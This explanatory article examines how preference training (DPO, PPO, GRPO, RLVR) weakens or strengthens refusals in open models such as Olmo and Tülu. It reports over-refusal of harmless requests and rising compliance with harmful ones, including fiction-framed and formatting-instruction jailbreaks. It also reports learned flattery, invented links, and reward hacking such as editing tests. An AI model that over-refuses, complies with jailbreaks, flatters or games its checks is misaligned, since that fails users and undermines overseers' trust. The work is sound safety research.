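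The evaluation has two weaknesses. Lambert and colleagues held back some benchmarks until development was over, to check whether they had fitted the recipe too closely to their own tests, but they did this for every skill except safety. WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest come from the same projects as most of the safety training data. The team removed training prompts that overlapped with the tests, but the remaining prompts probably resemble the test prompts in style, so the model may do worse on other kinds of harmful requests.

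### Refusals before and after DPO on Olmo 3's data

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied the DPO stage of four models. Most of the team works at Goodfire, a company that studies what models compute internally. Two Olmo models and one based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B trained on Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a set of 259,922 preference pairs that the Allen Institute built for the Instruct version of Olmo 3. The fourth model, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, trained on its own set of about 337,000 pairs. For the Olmo and Tülu models, the researchers started from the institute's SFT checkpoints and repeated the DPO stage. For the Llama model, they ran both SFT and DPO themselves.

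Their safety score includes XSTest, Do-Anything-Now, the harmful part of WildJailbreak, and StrongREJECT (another test of compliance with harmful requests). It also includes HarmBench, both in its plain form and with five kinds of jailbreak. They reported the harmless part of WildJailbreak separately, which makes over-refusal easier to see than in the Tülu 3 average. General accuracy is the mean of 17 tasks in mathematics, logic and knowledge. Each table cell gives the figure after SFT and then after DPO.

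| Model | Safety score | Harmful-response rate | Harmless requests refused | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci | 84.9 → 75.8 | 15.7% → 21.7% | 11.2% → 1.2% | 40.4 → 43.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 87.4 → 83.0 | 12.0% → 13.2% | 10.4% → 2.0% | 54.1 → 62.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 90.4 → 81.5 | 9.0% → 14.3% | 10.0% → 0.0% | 58.8 → 69.8 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 91.1 → 77.5 | 7.4% → 19.7% | 11.6% → 2.4% | 50.7 → 62.3 |

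All four models gave more harmful responses after DPO, but the size of the increase varied widely. Tülu 3 70B's rate of harmful responses rose to more than two and a half times its earlier level, while Olmo 3 7B's rose by only about a tenth. Every model also refused far fewer harmless requests, so part of DPO's effect was to make the models less likely to refuse any request. This tradeoff looks reasonable for Olmo 3 7B, which stopped refusing most of the harmless requests it had previously refused and gave only slightly more harmful responses, but it is much harder to defend for Tülu 3 70B.

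Bhalla and colleagues also found a much larger fall for Tülu 3 70B than its developers did, at 13.6 points against 5.4. The two teams used different benchmarks, and Bhalla and colleagues devoted a larger share of their tests to jailbreaks and a smaller share to harmless prompts. They also repeated the DPO run themselves and tested the resulting model, so the benchmarks may not explain the whole difference.

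Many of the new failures involved fiction. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a company blog post about the same research, describes preference pairs in which the prompt sets a harmful request in an invented world where ordinary ethics don't apply. The chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. In the phone example, a user might ask for a story whose hero secretly reads his girlfriend's messages, with every technical step spelled out, and those steps would work just as well outside the story. Before training on the unmodified pairs, a model refused a request for illegal weapon modifications presented as research for a thriller. After training, it tried to comply.

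Some of the refusals that DPO removed weren't protecting anyone from serious harm. One group of preference pairs, about 0.3% of Dolci, centres on fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass wind and kill the fish. The chosen answers describe the scene in detail and the rejected ones politely decline. Llama's replies to such prompts averaged 3.26 across seven markers of the genre after SFT and 3.87 after DPO. Hardly anyone would have written a test for this, which shows that a few hundred pairs in a set of 260,000 can concern a narrow kind of request that no benchmark covers. The researchers also found pairs that taught flattery in certain contexts and pairs that taught the model to add links, which were usually invented.

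Goodfire has a commercial reason to show that preference data has hidden problems. It is building these methods into Silico, a product for people who train models, and the blog post invites readers to sign up for it. The main finding is still credible, because Tülu 3's developers had already published scores that moved the same way, and anyone can download the data to check the pairs. Ai2, whose data and models are at fault, also repeats the finding without disputing it.

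### Predicting the change from the preference pairs

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to predict what a model would learn from DPO before running DPO. For each preference pair, they looked for concepts that appear in the chosen answer but not in the rejected one.

The model's internal activity as it reads a text is a long list of numbers that is hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes this activity using about 65,000 features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as religious language or the stock phrases of a refusal. The researchers grouped features that tend to be active on the same texts into 814 clusters.

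Next they ran the SFT model over both answers in every pair and sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appeared in either answer. They deliberately ignored which answer was chosen, so two pairs about graphic violence would land in the same group even if the chosen answer refused in one and complied in the other. If they had used the preference labels to form the groups, each group would have shown a consistent preference by construction, and the test that follows would have been uninformative.

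For each pair and each cluster of features they then computed

$$u=\frac{n_c-n_r}{n}$$

where n is the number of features in the cluster, n<sub>c</sub> the number active only in the chosen answer, and n<sub>r</sub> the number active only in the rejected one. A feature counts as active if it responds to more than 1% of the answer's tokens. Suppose a cluster of 10 features represents refusal. In one pair, 6 of them are active only in the rejected answer and 1 only in the chosen answer, so u is −0.5. The prediction for a whole group of pairs is

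$$\Delta=\bar u_{\text{inside}}-\bar u_{\text{outside}}$$

the average of u inside the group minus its average over all the other pairs. If the averages are −0.40 and +0.02, Δ is −0.42, and the preference labels in that group select against refusal much more than they do elsewhere. The subtraction matters because chosen answers tend to be longer, for example, and a longer answer activates more features of every kind. As a further check, the researchers split the data in two and kept only results with the same sign in both halves.

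To test the predictions, researchers ran DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, collected answers to Dolci prompts from the SFT and DPO models, and measured how much each cluster's activity had changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes across clusters (R² = 0.9). Refusal was among the concepts that DPO was predicted to alter, and the safety benchmarks confirmed that it did.

That figure is impressive, but it describes clusters of features rather than rates of refusal, so a developer can't use it to calculate that harmful responses will rise from 15.7% to 21.7%. Someone also has to work out what each cluster means, which the researchers did by having GPT-5-mini propose descriptions and then reading examples themselves. The test prompts came from the same dataset as the predictions, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of requests.

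A second version of the method first groups prompts by theme, then compares the chosen and rejected answers within each group. This can separate refusals of dangerous requests from refusals to give ordinary advice. Its R² was only 0.58. Many of the themes cover about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. The method is therefore least accurate for narrow, context-specific behaviour, which ordinary benchmarks are also most likely to miss.

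Readers of the Tülu 3 report could already have guessed that DPO on similar data would lower safety scores. The new method can also find the preference pairs involved before training. In the opening summary of its blog post, the company promises to predict what "RL" will amplify, but it tested only DPO and lists RLVR among the stages it still wants to include.

### Harmful requests with a formatting instruction in OLMo 2

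Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Goodfire, 2026), an earlier study of OLMo 2, found a much narrower failure. When the user added a harmless instruction about the answer's format to certain harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter model refused them after SFT but answered them after DPO. Without that instruction, both versions refused.

The two researchers took 120 such prompts from a public collection of a million real chatbot conversations, generated 100 answers to each, and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each answer was harmful. The average rate of harmful answers rose sharply between the SFT and DPO checkpoints. One prompt asked for a message spreading false information about a business competitor. The SFT model complied in none of its 100 answers, with or without the formatting instruction. The DPO model also never complied without the instruction, but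 it complied in 95 of 100 answers when the instruction was included. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version, and it also appeared on a separate set of more natural prompts.

It is unclear how common the failure is. The researchers had another model, Grok 4, write 8,000 prompts covering 20 categories of harm. They kept a prompt only if the DPO model gave a harmful answer with the formatting instruction and harmless answers in every other condition. About 2% of the prompts (150) passed, but this isn't an estimate of how often the DPO model fails, because the filter also discarded prompts that produced any harmful answer without the instruction.

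They used those 150 prompts to search the training data. For each prompt, they had the SFT model read its own refusal and the DPO model's harmful answer, and measured the difference in its internal activity between the two. The average of these differences is a direction that represents the new behaviour. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they likewise subtracted the activity on the rejected answer from the activity on the chosen one. Pairs whose difference points in nearly the same direction as the behaviour are the most likely to have caused it.

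In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected answer refused. The prompts often contained detailed instructions on tone and format. The top five requests were for crude or sexual comic fiction, some of it about real people, and a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The lowest-ranked pairs instead had refusals as the chosen answers, including some refusals of harmless requests, such as one for a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme.

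Goodfire describes the highest-ranked pairs as apparently mislabelled. That is fair if the aim was to refuse such requests, but the labels came from GPT-4o's ratings, as in Tülu 3. People could also reasonably disagree about some of the pairs. For example, mocking a public figure's looks is unkind, but many assistants would allow it.

The researchers got better evidence that these pairs mattered by repeating the DPO stage with altered data. When they removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the set, the rate of harmful answers on the 120 prompts fell by 63%. Keeping the pairs but swapping their chosen and rejected labels cut the rate by 78%, but slightly worsened results on grade-school mathematics. Twenty models had written the answers in the dataset, and removing every pair that included an answer from any of four particular models cut the rate by 84%.

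Each run began from the same SFT checkpoint, so the changes to the data caused the improvement. But over a third of the behaviour remained after 30,000 pairs were removed, so some of it came from pairs the search had ranked lower. Different ways of ranking the data also produced different sets of four models, so the 84% is weak evidence against any particular model. According to the main text, removing pairs didn't harm results on over-refusal, but according to an appendix, both removal and swapping slightly increased over-refusal.

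The researchers also compared a random sample of training pairs with a random sample of real user prompts, without specifying what behaviour to look for. They found a more general rise in compliance with harmful requests, even though some of the related pairs rewarded refusal and others rewarded compliance. A developer who finds good refusal examples in a preference dataset therefore can't conclude that the dataset as a whole will strengthen refusals.

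### Rare failures after RLVR

The Tülu 3 scores suggest that RLVR had little consistent effect on safety, but a small test on OLMo 2 shows how a benchmark can miss changes at this stage. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) tracks the 1-billion-parameter model's responses to one harmful request during RLVR training.

| Point in RLVR training | Harmful answers |
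|---|---|
| Before it began | None in 50,000 |
| After 5% of the run | None in 50,000 |
| After 30% of the run | About 1 in 300 |
| At the end | About 1 in 100 |

With no failures in 50,000 attempts, the true compliance rate before RLVR was very probably below 3 in 50,000, or about 1 in 17,000. RLVR therefore made compliance at least 150 times more common on this request. But the test covered only one mild request to one small model, so it doesn't show that RLVR weakens refusals in general. The request was for something hurtful to say about a birthday party, and some of the answers counted as harmful went on to explain why the remark was unkind.

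Its main purpose was to demonstrate a way of finding such changes early. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every candidate a score called a logit. The method compares the logits before and after some training and exaggerates the difference:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose training has raised the logit of the first word of a harmful answer by 0.2 and left the other logits unchanged. The odds of that word rise by a factor of about 1.2, which is nearly impossible to notice if the word was very unlikely before. This test set α to 20, which makes the total increase 4.2 and raises the odds by a factor of about 67. After 5% of the RLVR run, the amplified model gave a harmful answer about once in 25 attempts, whereas ordinary sampling had found none in 50,000. Goodfire warns that the amplified rate can't be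 used to estimate how often the real model fails, so the method can only suggest what to test.

### How averages miss these failures

The developers' scores are compatible with Goodfire's findings. The Tülu 3 safety score fell after DPO, and only the overall average rose. The averages can't show how much a loss in safety may vary across kinds of request.

Suppose that 2% of the harmful prompts in a benchmark carry a formatting instruction, and that compliance with those prompts rises from 0 to 95%. The benchmark's refusal rate on harmful prompts falls by 1.9 points, which a developer might reasonably accept in return for better mathematics and chat. If half the benchmark tests over-refusal and the model answers 5 percentage points more of those harmless prompts, the combined score rises by about 1.5 points. But the model would rarely refuse a harmful prompt from a user who happened to attach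 a formatting instruction.

A benchmark can also overstate a model's safety if it takes only the most likely answer to each prompt, as Tülu 3's safety tests did. If a model refuses a request 99 times in 100, its most likely answer will almost certainly be a refusal, so the test will count it as safe. But someone who has downloaded the weights can ask as often as they like. With a 1% chance of compliance each time, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

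## Do weak refusals come from the algorithm, the data or the effort spent on safety?

Most of the evidence suggests that weak refusals come from the data, including how much of it teaches a model to refuse. DPO can lower a model's refusal rate even when the developer's only aim is to raise it, but in the best-documented case this happened because the two answers in most preference pairs were too similar. Online training is less affected by poor preference data, though it can also fail when the model almost never refuses at the start of training. Comparisons of released models suggest that developers' effort matters a great deal, but the models differ in too many other ways to measure its effect.

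### Likelihood displacement

DPO rewards a model for widening the gap between two answers, even if both become less likely. Take the pair from the earlier example, with β at 0.1 and starting log-probabilities of −50 for the chosen answer and −55 for the rejected one. Suppose training lowers these to −52 and −75. The gap widens by 18, which β scales to 1.8, so the loss is −log σ(1.8), or about 0.153. This is lower, and so better by DPO's measure, than the earlier 0.403, even though the chosen answer has become about seven times less likely instead of about seven times more likely.

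The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so if these two both become less likely, answers outside the pair must become more likely, and the loss doesn't measure those. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A model has three possible answers, with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only preference pair favours the first over the second. The loss is lowest whenever the second answer has a probability of 0, even if the model gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time. For the request about the girlfriend's phone, the first answer might be a refusal that suggests a conversation about trust, the second a curt refusal, and the third the instructions.

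PPO could not learn to give an answer that the reference model never gives, because its KL penalty for that answer would be infinite. Real models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero. But in a simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO still raised the probability of an answer that was not in its data from 0.11 to 0.23.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. To see how little it takes to produce the catastrophic kind, they trained models on one-word answers to a single prompt, in which the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over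 ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

This happens because a language model represents each token as a vector, and a DPO step on a one-word pair favours tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one. In an invented example, the first coordinate measures how negative a word is and the second how plain it is, so that "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). If "No" is chosen and "Never" rejected, the difference is (−1, 1). Multiplying each word's coordinates by the matching ones in the difference and adding the results gives 2 for "Yes", 0 for "No" and −2 for "Never". "Yes" gains most because "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving away from "Never" also means moving away from negation.

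For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

where H<sub>c</sub> and H<sub>r</sub> are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. A high score means that the two answers look alike to the model. The team sorted the UltraFeedback pairs by this score and ran DPO on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Pairs with high scores made the chosen answers much less likely, while pairs with low scores made them more likely. Counting the textual edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

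### When training to refuse lowers the refusal rate

The same team then tried to make two released models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more often. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, had each model write two answers to each prompt, and used a judge model to label which answers were refusals. They always ranked a refusal above an answer that complied, and used a reward model to rank two answers of the same kind. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held back from training.

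Both models had already refused most of these prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. In those pairs, DPO was teaching the models to prefer one refusal to another, as it had taught OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never". Training only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal also lowered the refusal rate.

Filtering the training data fixed this without a new algorithm. When the team kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, ordinary DPO raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the chosen answer, prevented the fall but raised refusals less than the filter did. DPO on human-labelled answers from a range of other models caused no displacement.

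The result points to both the algorithm and the data. DPO's loss allowed refusals to become less likely, but it made them more likely once the preference pairs contrasted clearly. This result is also a poor guide to the regressions in Tülu and Olmo, where Goodfire found pairs whose chosen answer complied with a harmful request. DPO could weaken refusals there by training the model to prefer those answers.

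### Replies and fixes since 2024

Likelihood displacement can occur without weakening refusals. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained base models from eight families on the same SFT data and safety preference pairs. DPO was among the best methods at resisting harmful requests, even though the chosen answers became much less likely in the run they tracked, on Gemma 2. The displaced probability evidently didn't go mainly to harmful answers. However, DPO also made the models refuse more harmless requests and give worse answers in general.

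Their own method, Suan, adds a penalty for each answer separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_R=\sum_{y\in\{y_c,\,y_r\}}\log\cosh\!\left(\frac12\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

The penalty is zero when an answer is as likely as it was under the reference model, and it grows as the answer becomes more or less likely. In the worked example, the chosen answer's fall would add 0.43 to the penalty and the rejected answer's much larger fall would add 9.31, before applying the weight the developer sets. Suan did nearly as well as DPO on harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. But the comparison favoured Suan, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings and ran the rival methods with their published defaults.

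Several other fixes change the training objective or procedure. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a two-level procedure, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with other measures of distance. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) looks for small changes to the model that make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, as people usually assume DPO does.

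The older remedy of adding an SFT term also appears to work. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that adding one to DPO largely prevents the decline in the chosen answer's probability, although it did not test the same setup without the term. It also cites a 2026 paper by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed plain DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. Since Razin and colleagues' filter also did better than their modified loss, a developer whose model refuses weakly would do well to check the preference pairs first.

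DPO has improved refusals in some small projects and failed in others. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a Hausa model refused 40.5% of harmless requests after SFT. DPO cut this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful request in the test. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that DPO often reduced successful jailbreaks at least as much as the paper's own method, but reduced helpfulness more.

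The Brazilian-Portuguese model in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) had the opposite problem. Its developers tried DPO three times, and the model still complied with harmful requests each time. One run had nearly perfect training measures, yet the model refused none of the 16 harmful prompts held back for testing. Those measures track which of two answers the model ranks higher, but the model can still be very unlikely to write the higher-ranked answer. A refusal that starts with a one-in-a-million chance and becomes 100 times more likely will still appear only once in 10,000 attempts. The developers then turned to SFT on safety data, which raises the probability of refusals directly.

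### PPO and DPO on the same safety data

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of DPO and PPO on safety. They started from Llama 2 7B after ordinary SFT and used SafeRLHF, a public dataset that labels each answer as safe or unsafe and records which of two answers is more helpful. They treated the more helpful answer as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They then scored the results with models that had not been used in training. The table shows helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model that the dataset's creators released.

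| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after more SFT, on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO in four rounds on the model's own answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |

In the plain comparison, PPO led DPO by 44 points on safety. More SFT and better-chosen pairs closed 40 of those points with the DPO loss unchanged, so the algorithm can't account for most of the gap by itself. The extra SFT alone added 16 points, which is evidence that effort matters. Removing the pairs of two safe answers added another 15, as expected from Razin and colleagues' results, but helpfulness fell sharply because those pairs had also taught it. Rounds of DPO on fresh answers then matched PPO's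 safety.

PPO still reached 99.5% from the weaker starting model and the unfiltered data, and it remained more helpful than the DPO models that came close to it on safety. Ivison and colleagues found a similar pattern, with PPO's only safety advantage in their tests coming on the dataset whose votes favoured unsafe answers. Online training seems to make a model less sensitive to bad preference pairs, probably because the reward model also scores answers outside those pairs.

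### GRPO when the model rarely refuses

GRPO also scores fresh answers, but it learns only from differences within a group. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, work out how often a group contains both safe and unsafe answers. If each answer is safe with probability p and the group has G answers, the chance is

$$P_{\text{mix}}=1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

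If the model gives a safe answer half the time, nearly every group of eight answers is mixed, containing both safe and unsafe ones. If it gives a safe answer only 2% of the time, about 15% of groups are mixed, and the model learns almost nothing from the rest. In one of the team's trial runs, half of the groups were entirely unsafe. Developers often add an entropy bonus, which rewards varied answers. In an entirely unsafe group, this bonus pushes the model towards a wider range of harmful answers, and the team saw that happen on difficult prompts.

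Chen and colleagues tested GRPO on two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and two of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. Beacon is the team's modified version of GRPO.

| Model | As released | After GRPO | After Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% | 33.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 20.0% | 2.1% |
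| R1-Distill-7B | 57.9% | 30.8% | 21.5% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 52.0% | 13.0% | 8.2% |

Plain GRPO made the smallest Qwen model slightly worse, mainly because its rate on StrongREJECT rose from 8.3% to 32.0%. It greatly improved the 8-billion-parameter R1 model, but that model then refused 25.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 0.4%. ThinkSafe, a rival method that uses safety data written by the model itself, did better than GRPO on both Qwen models but worse on both R1 models. These mixed results make it hard to argue that online training produces reliable refusals by itself.

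For each harmful prompt, Beacon adds an SFT term that raises the probability of a prepared safe answer, so the model still learns when every answer in its group is unsafe. It also discards the least informative answers and uses separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. Manacá's developers added example refusals too, after DPO failed to make their model refuse. Neither algorithm can make refusals common unless the model already refuses sometimes.

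### Who wrote the answers in the pairs

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the algorithm, DPO, fixed and varied where the answers in the preference pairs came from. They gave six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters the same SFT, including 50,000 safety examples, then ran DPO on pairs built from the same 10,000 safety prompts. They tested the resulting models on 100 prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and counted an answer as a successful jailbreak if GPT-4o gave it the highest of five harmfulness ratings. Three of the six models show the range of results.

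| How the team built the pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer chosen, the model's own rejected | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| A larger model's answer chosen, the model's own rejected | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| The dataset's original pairs, labelled by people | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| Best and worst from 11 models, picked by a reward model | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers, picked by a reward model | 16% | 3% | 29% |

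All six models had their lowest jailbreak rate when trained on pairs they had generated themselves. In a parallel experiment on UltraFeedback prompts, the source of the answers barely affected general ability. Average scores on five standard benchmarks stayed within about two points of each other, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the difference in safety.

Wang and colleagues think the models learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate chosen from rejected answers almost perfectly. A model can fit such pairs by sounding more like GPT-4o without becoming more careful. The team could not identify which stylistic features were responsible. In a follow-up on pairs whose chosen answers came from the original dataset, the jailbreak rate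 was 51%, compared with 49% after they matched the answers' lengths, 60% after they removed odd formatting, and 53% after they matched how relevant the answers were to the prompt.

Part of the effect comes from checking that the chosen answer was safer than the rejected one, which a reward model did for the last two rows of the table but nobody did for the first two. For Mistral, that check accounts for nearly the whole difference, since the rate was 5% with answers from 11 models and 3% with its own. For Llama, it accounts for a little over half. Who wrote the answers still seems to matter, but less than the comparison with GPT-4o suggests.

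The models in Razin and colleagues' experiment also wrote their own pairs, but their refusal rates fell by 26 and 41 percentage points. The results probably differ because the starting models did. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT already refused most requests, so two samples from either were usually both refusals. Wang and colleagues' models had only been through SFT and probably still gave many harmful answers, so the reward model could pair safe answers with harmful ones. Self-written pairs should therefore help when one answer is safe and the other unsafe, which developers can check before training.

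### How DPO amplifies a bias in the labels

A result from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps explain why a modest number of bad labels can do so much damage. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, π<sub>c</sub> and π<sub>r</sub>, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

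Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a refusal and compliance, and refusals make up 40% of the chosen answers and 60% of the rejected ones. The ratio of chosen to rejected is 2/3 for the refusal and 3/2 for compliance. With β at 0.1, the formula raises both ratios to the tenth power, so the odds of refusing fall by a factor of about 3,300. Reversing the percentages would raise the odds by the same factor. Real training stops long before this point, but it moves the odds in the same direction, and a slight imbalance in the labels is enough to determine that direction.

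Labels in open datasets are often questionable. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the answers in several popular collections with an independent reward model. In the Tülu 3 data, UltraFeedback and two others, the answer labeled as better scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. These scores measure general quality rather than safety, and the reward model makes mistakes too. Still, if a fifth or more of all labels are open to dispute, the labels in narrow groups of pairs about harmful requests could easily favor the wrong answers on balance.

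### Repairing and filtering the data

Goodfire's repaired datasets are the strongest evidence that the data caused the Tülu and Olmo regressions. The company found the groups of pairs that rewarded compliance, changed either those pairs or their influence on training, and ran DPO again. According to Goodfire, the resulting models kept nearly all of the gain in general performance without the loss of safety, and again refused the request for illegal weapon modifications framed as research for a thriller. Since the algorithm was still DPO, much of the damage must have come from the original data or its weighting.

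The repairs worked less well on other habits. They only partly reduced the invented links that DPO had taught the models to add, and they didn't fully remove flattery in reply to nonsensical physics questions. To test the method, Goodfire added mentions of goblins to some of the answers in the dataset. After DPO on this data, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, even in unrelated contexts. Goodfire then used the method to find the altered pairs and remove the habit.

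A 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, at first seems to contradict Goodfire. Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviors that Olmo 3 7B acquires during SFT, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behavior, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most behaviors, this worked no better than deleting examples at random. Even removing every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers that used bold.

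Refusal was the main exception, because it depended on specific examples. The model refused less often when the highest-ranked examples were deleted than when random ones were. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the other habits but not refusal, and adding back the top-ranked quarter of the examples restored it. Rosser and Lee suspect that the partly trained model already had most of the other habits from seeing assistant-style text, and that almost any chat training would bring them out. Their experiment was small and concerned SFT rather than DPO, but like Goodfire's, it suggests that refusals respond to changes in particular data more readily than most other habits do.

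Filtering can also reduce the amount of data needed. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on different sets of safety pairs. One type of jailbreak succeeded 24.0% of the time after training on 1,000 high-quality pairs and 25.0% after training on 5,000 pairs from the full set. The two sets worked about equally well, though each result comes from a single run. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO with 5,406 filtered pairs did better than DPO with the larger original set.

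### Safety effort in released models

Tülu 3 and Meta's own assistant were both built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained with DPO, so comparing them gives a rough test of the effect of safety effort. Tülu 3's extensive safety training during SFT kept its safety score well above that of Meta's assistant, even after DPO weakened its refusals. However, some of the tests resembled Tülu 3's training data.

Tests by Chen and colleagues also suggest that weak refusals come from too little effort on safety. As released, the two R1 models gave harmful answers to more than half of the harmful prompts, about twice the rate of the Qwen3 models. DeepSeek had made these small models by SFT on R1's outputs, so neither DPO nor online reinforcement learning on them can explain the high rate. Additional safety training cut the rate for the 8-billion-parameter R1 model from 52% to 8% and slightly improved its average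 on reasoning tests. The model could therefore have refused much more often, but DeepSeek had apparently not made that a priority.

It is harder to say whether models trained online refuse better than Meta's DPO models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the SORRY-Bench prompts before Razin and colleagues retrained it. Qwen3-8B, whose family's recipe includes reinforcement learning, gave harmful answers to 26% of the prompts in Chen and colleagues' tests. The similarity between that 26% and the 25.6% that Llama didn't refuse is weak evidence that the models refuse equally well, because the prompts were different and one judge counted refusals while the other counted harmful answers. The models also came out about a year apart, and their developers used different pretraining data, amounts of safety data and reward signals. Comparisons with the largest models would also have to account for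 size and for the filters that companies place around their hosted services, which block some harmful requests before they reach the model and are absent when someone downloads the weights.

Even a comparison that controlled for all of this could mislead if it used only one model per method. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 models of 1 billion parameters the same safety training, SFT on Tülu 3's data followed by DPO. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then made two post-trained versions of each model that differed only in the order of the post-training examples.

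How often jailbreaks succeeded varied even with the algorithm and the safety data held fixed. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of this variation, differences between pretraining runs on the same data for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for the remaining 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the pretraining data's share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 70%.

Which jailbreaks worked depended even more on the individual pretraining run. When two models came from different pretraining runs on the same data, the same one of 91 jailbreak templates was the most effective on both in only 27% of cases. When only the order of the post-training examples differed, this rose to 67%. Someone who tests one DPO model and one online model against a few known jailbreaks could therefore find a large difference that neither algorithm caused. A fair test would need several pretraining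 runs for each method.

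## Does offline tuning protect a model from reward hacking?

Offline tuning gives only partial protection. Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the designers wanted. Offline tuning prevents one form of it, because the model can't test answers against a scorer until it finds a flaw. But a model tuned with DPO also learns accidental features of the preference pairs, such as the greater length of the preferred answers, and can exaggerate them until quality falls. Online training carries more risk of active cheating, such as editing the tests that check a program.

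### What a fixed dataset rules out

If the reward model in an online RLHF run overrates answers that cite many studies, the language model will eventually write such an answer and receive a high score. Training then makes it more likely to write similar answers, whether or not the studies they cite exist.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled the data used to train a second reward model, the proxy. The team then optimised answers against the proxy and tracked their gold score. Pushing the proxy's score too high could lower the gold score, which researchers call overoptimisation. The gold score followed a different curve under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one that scores highest.

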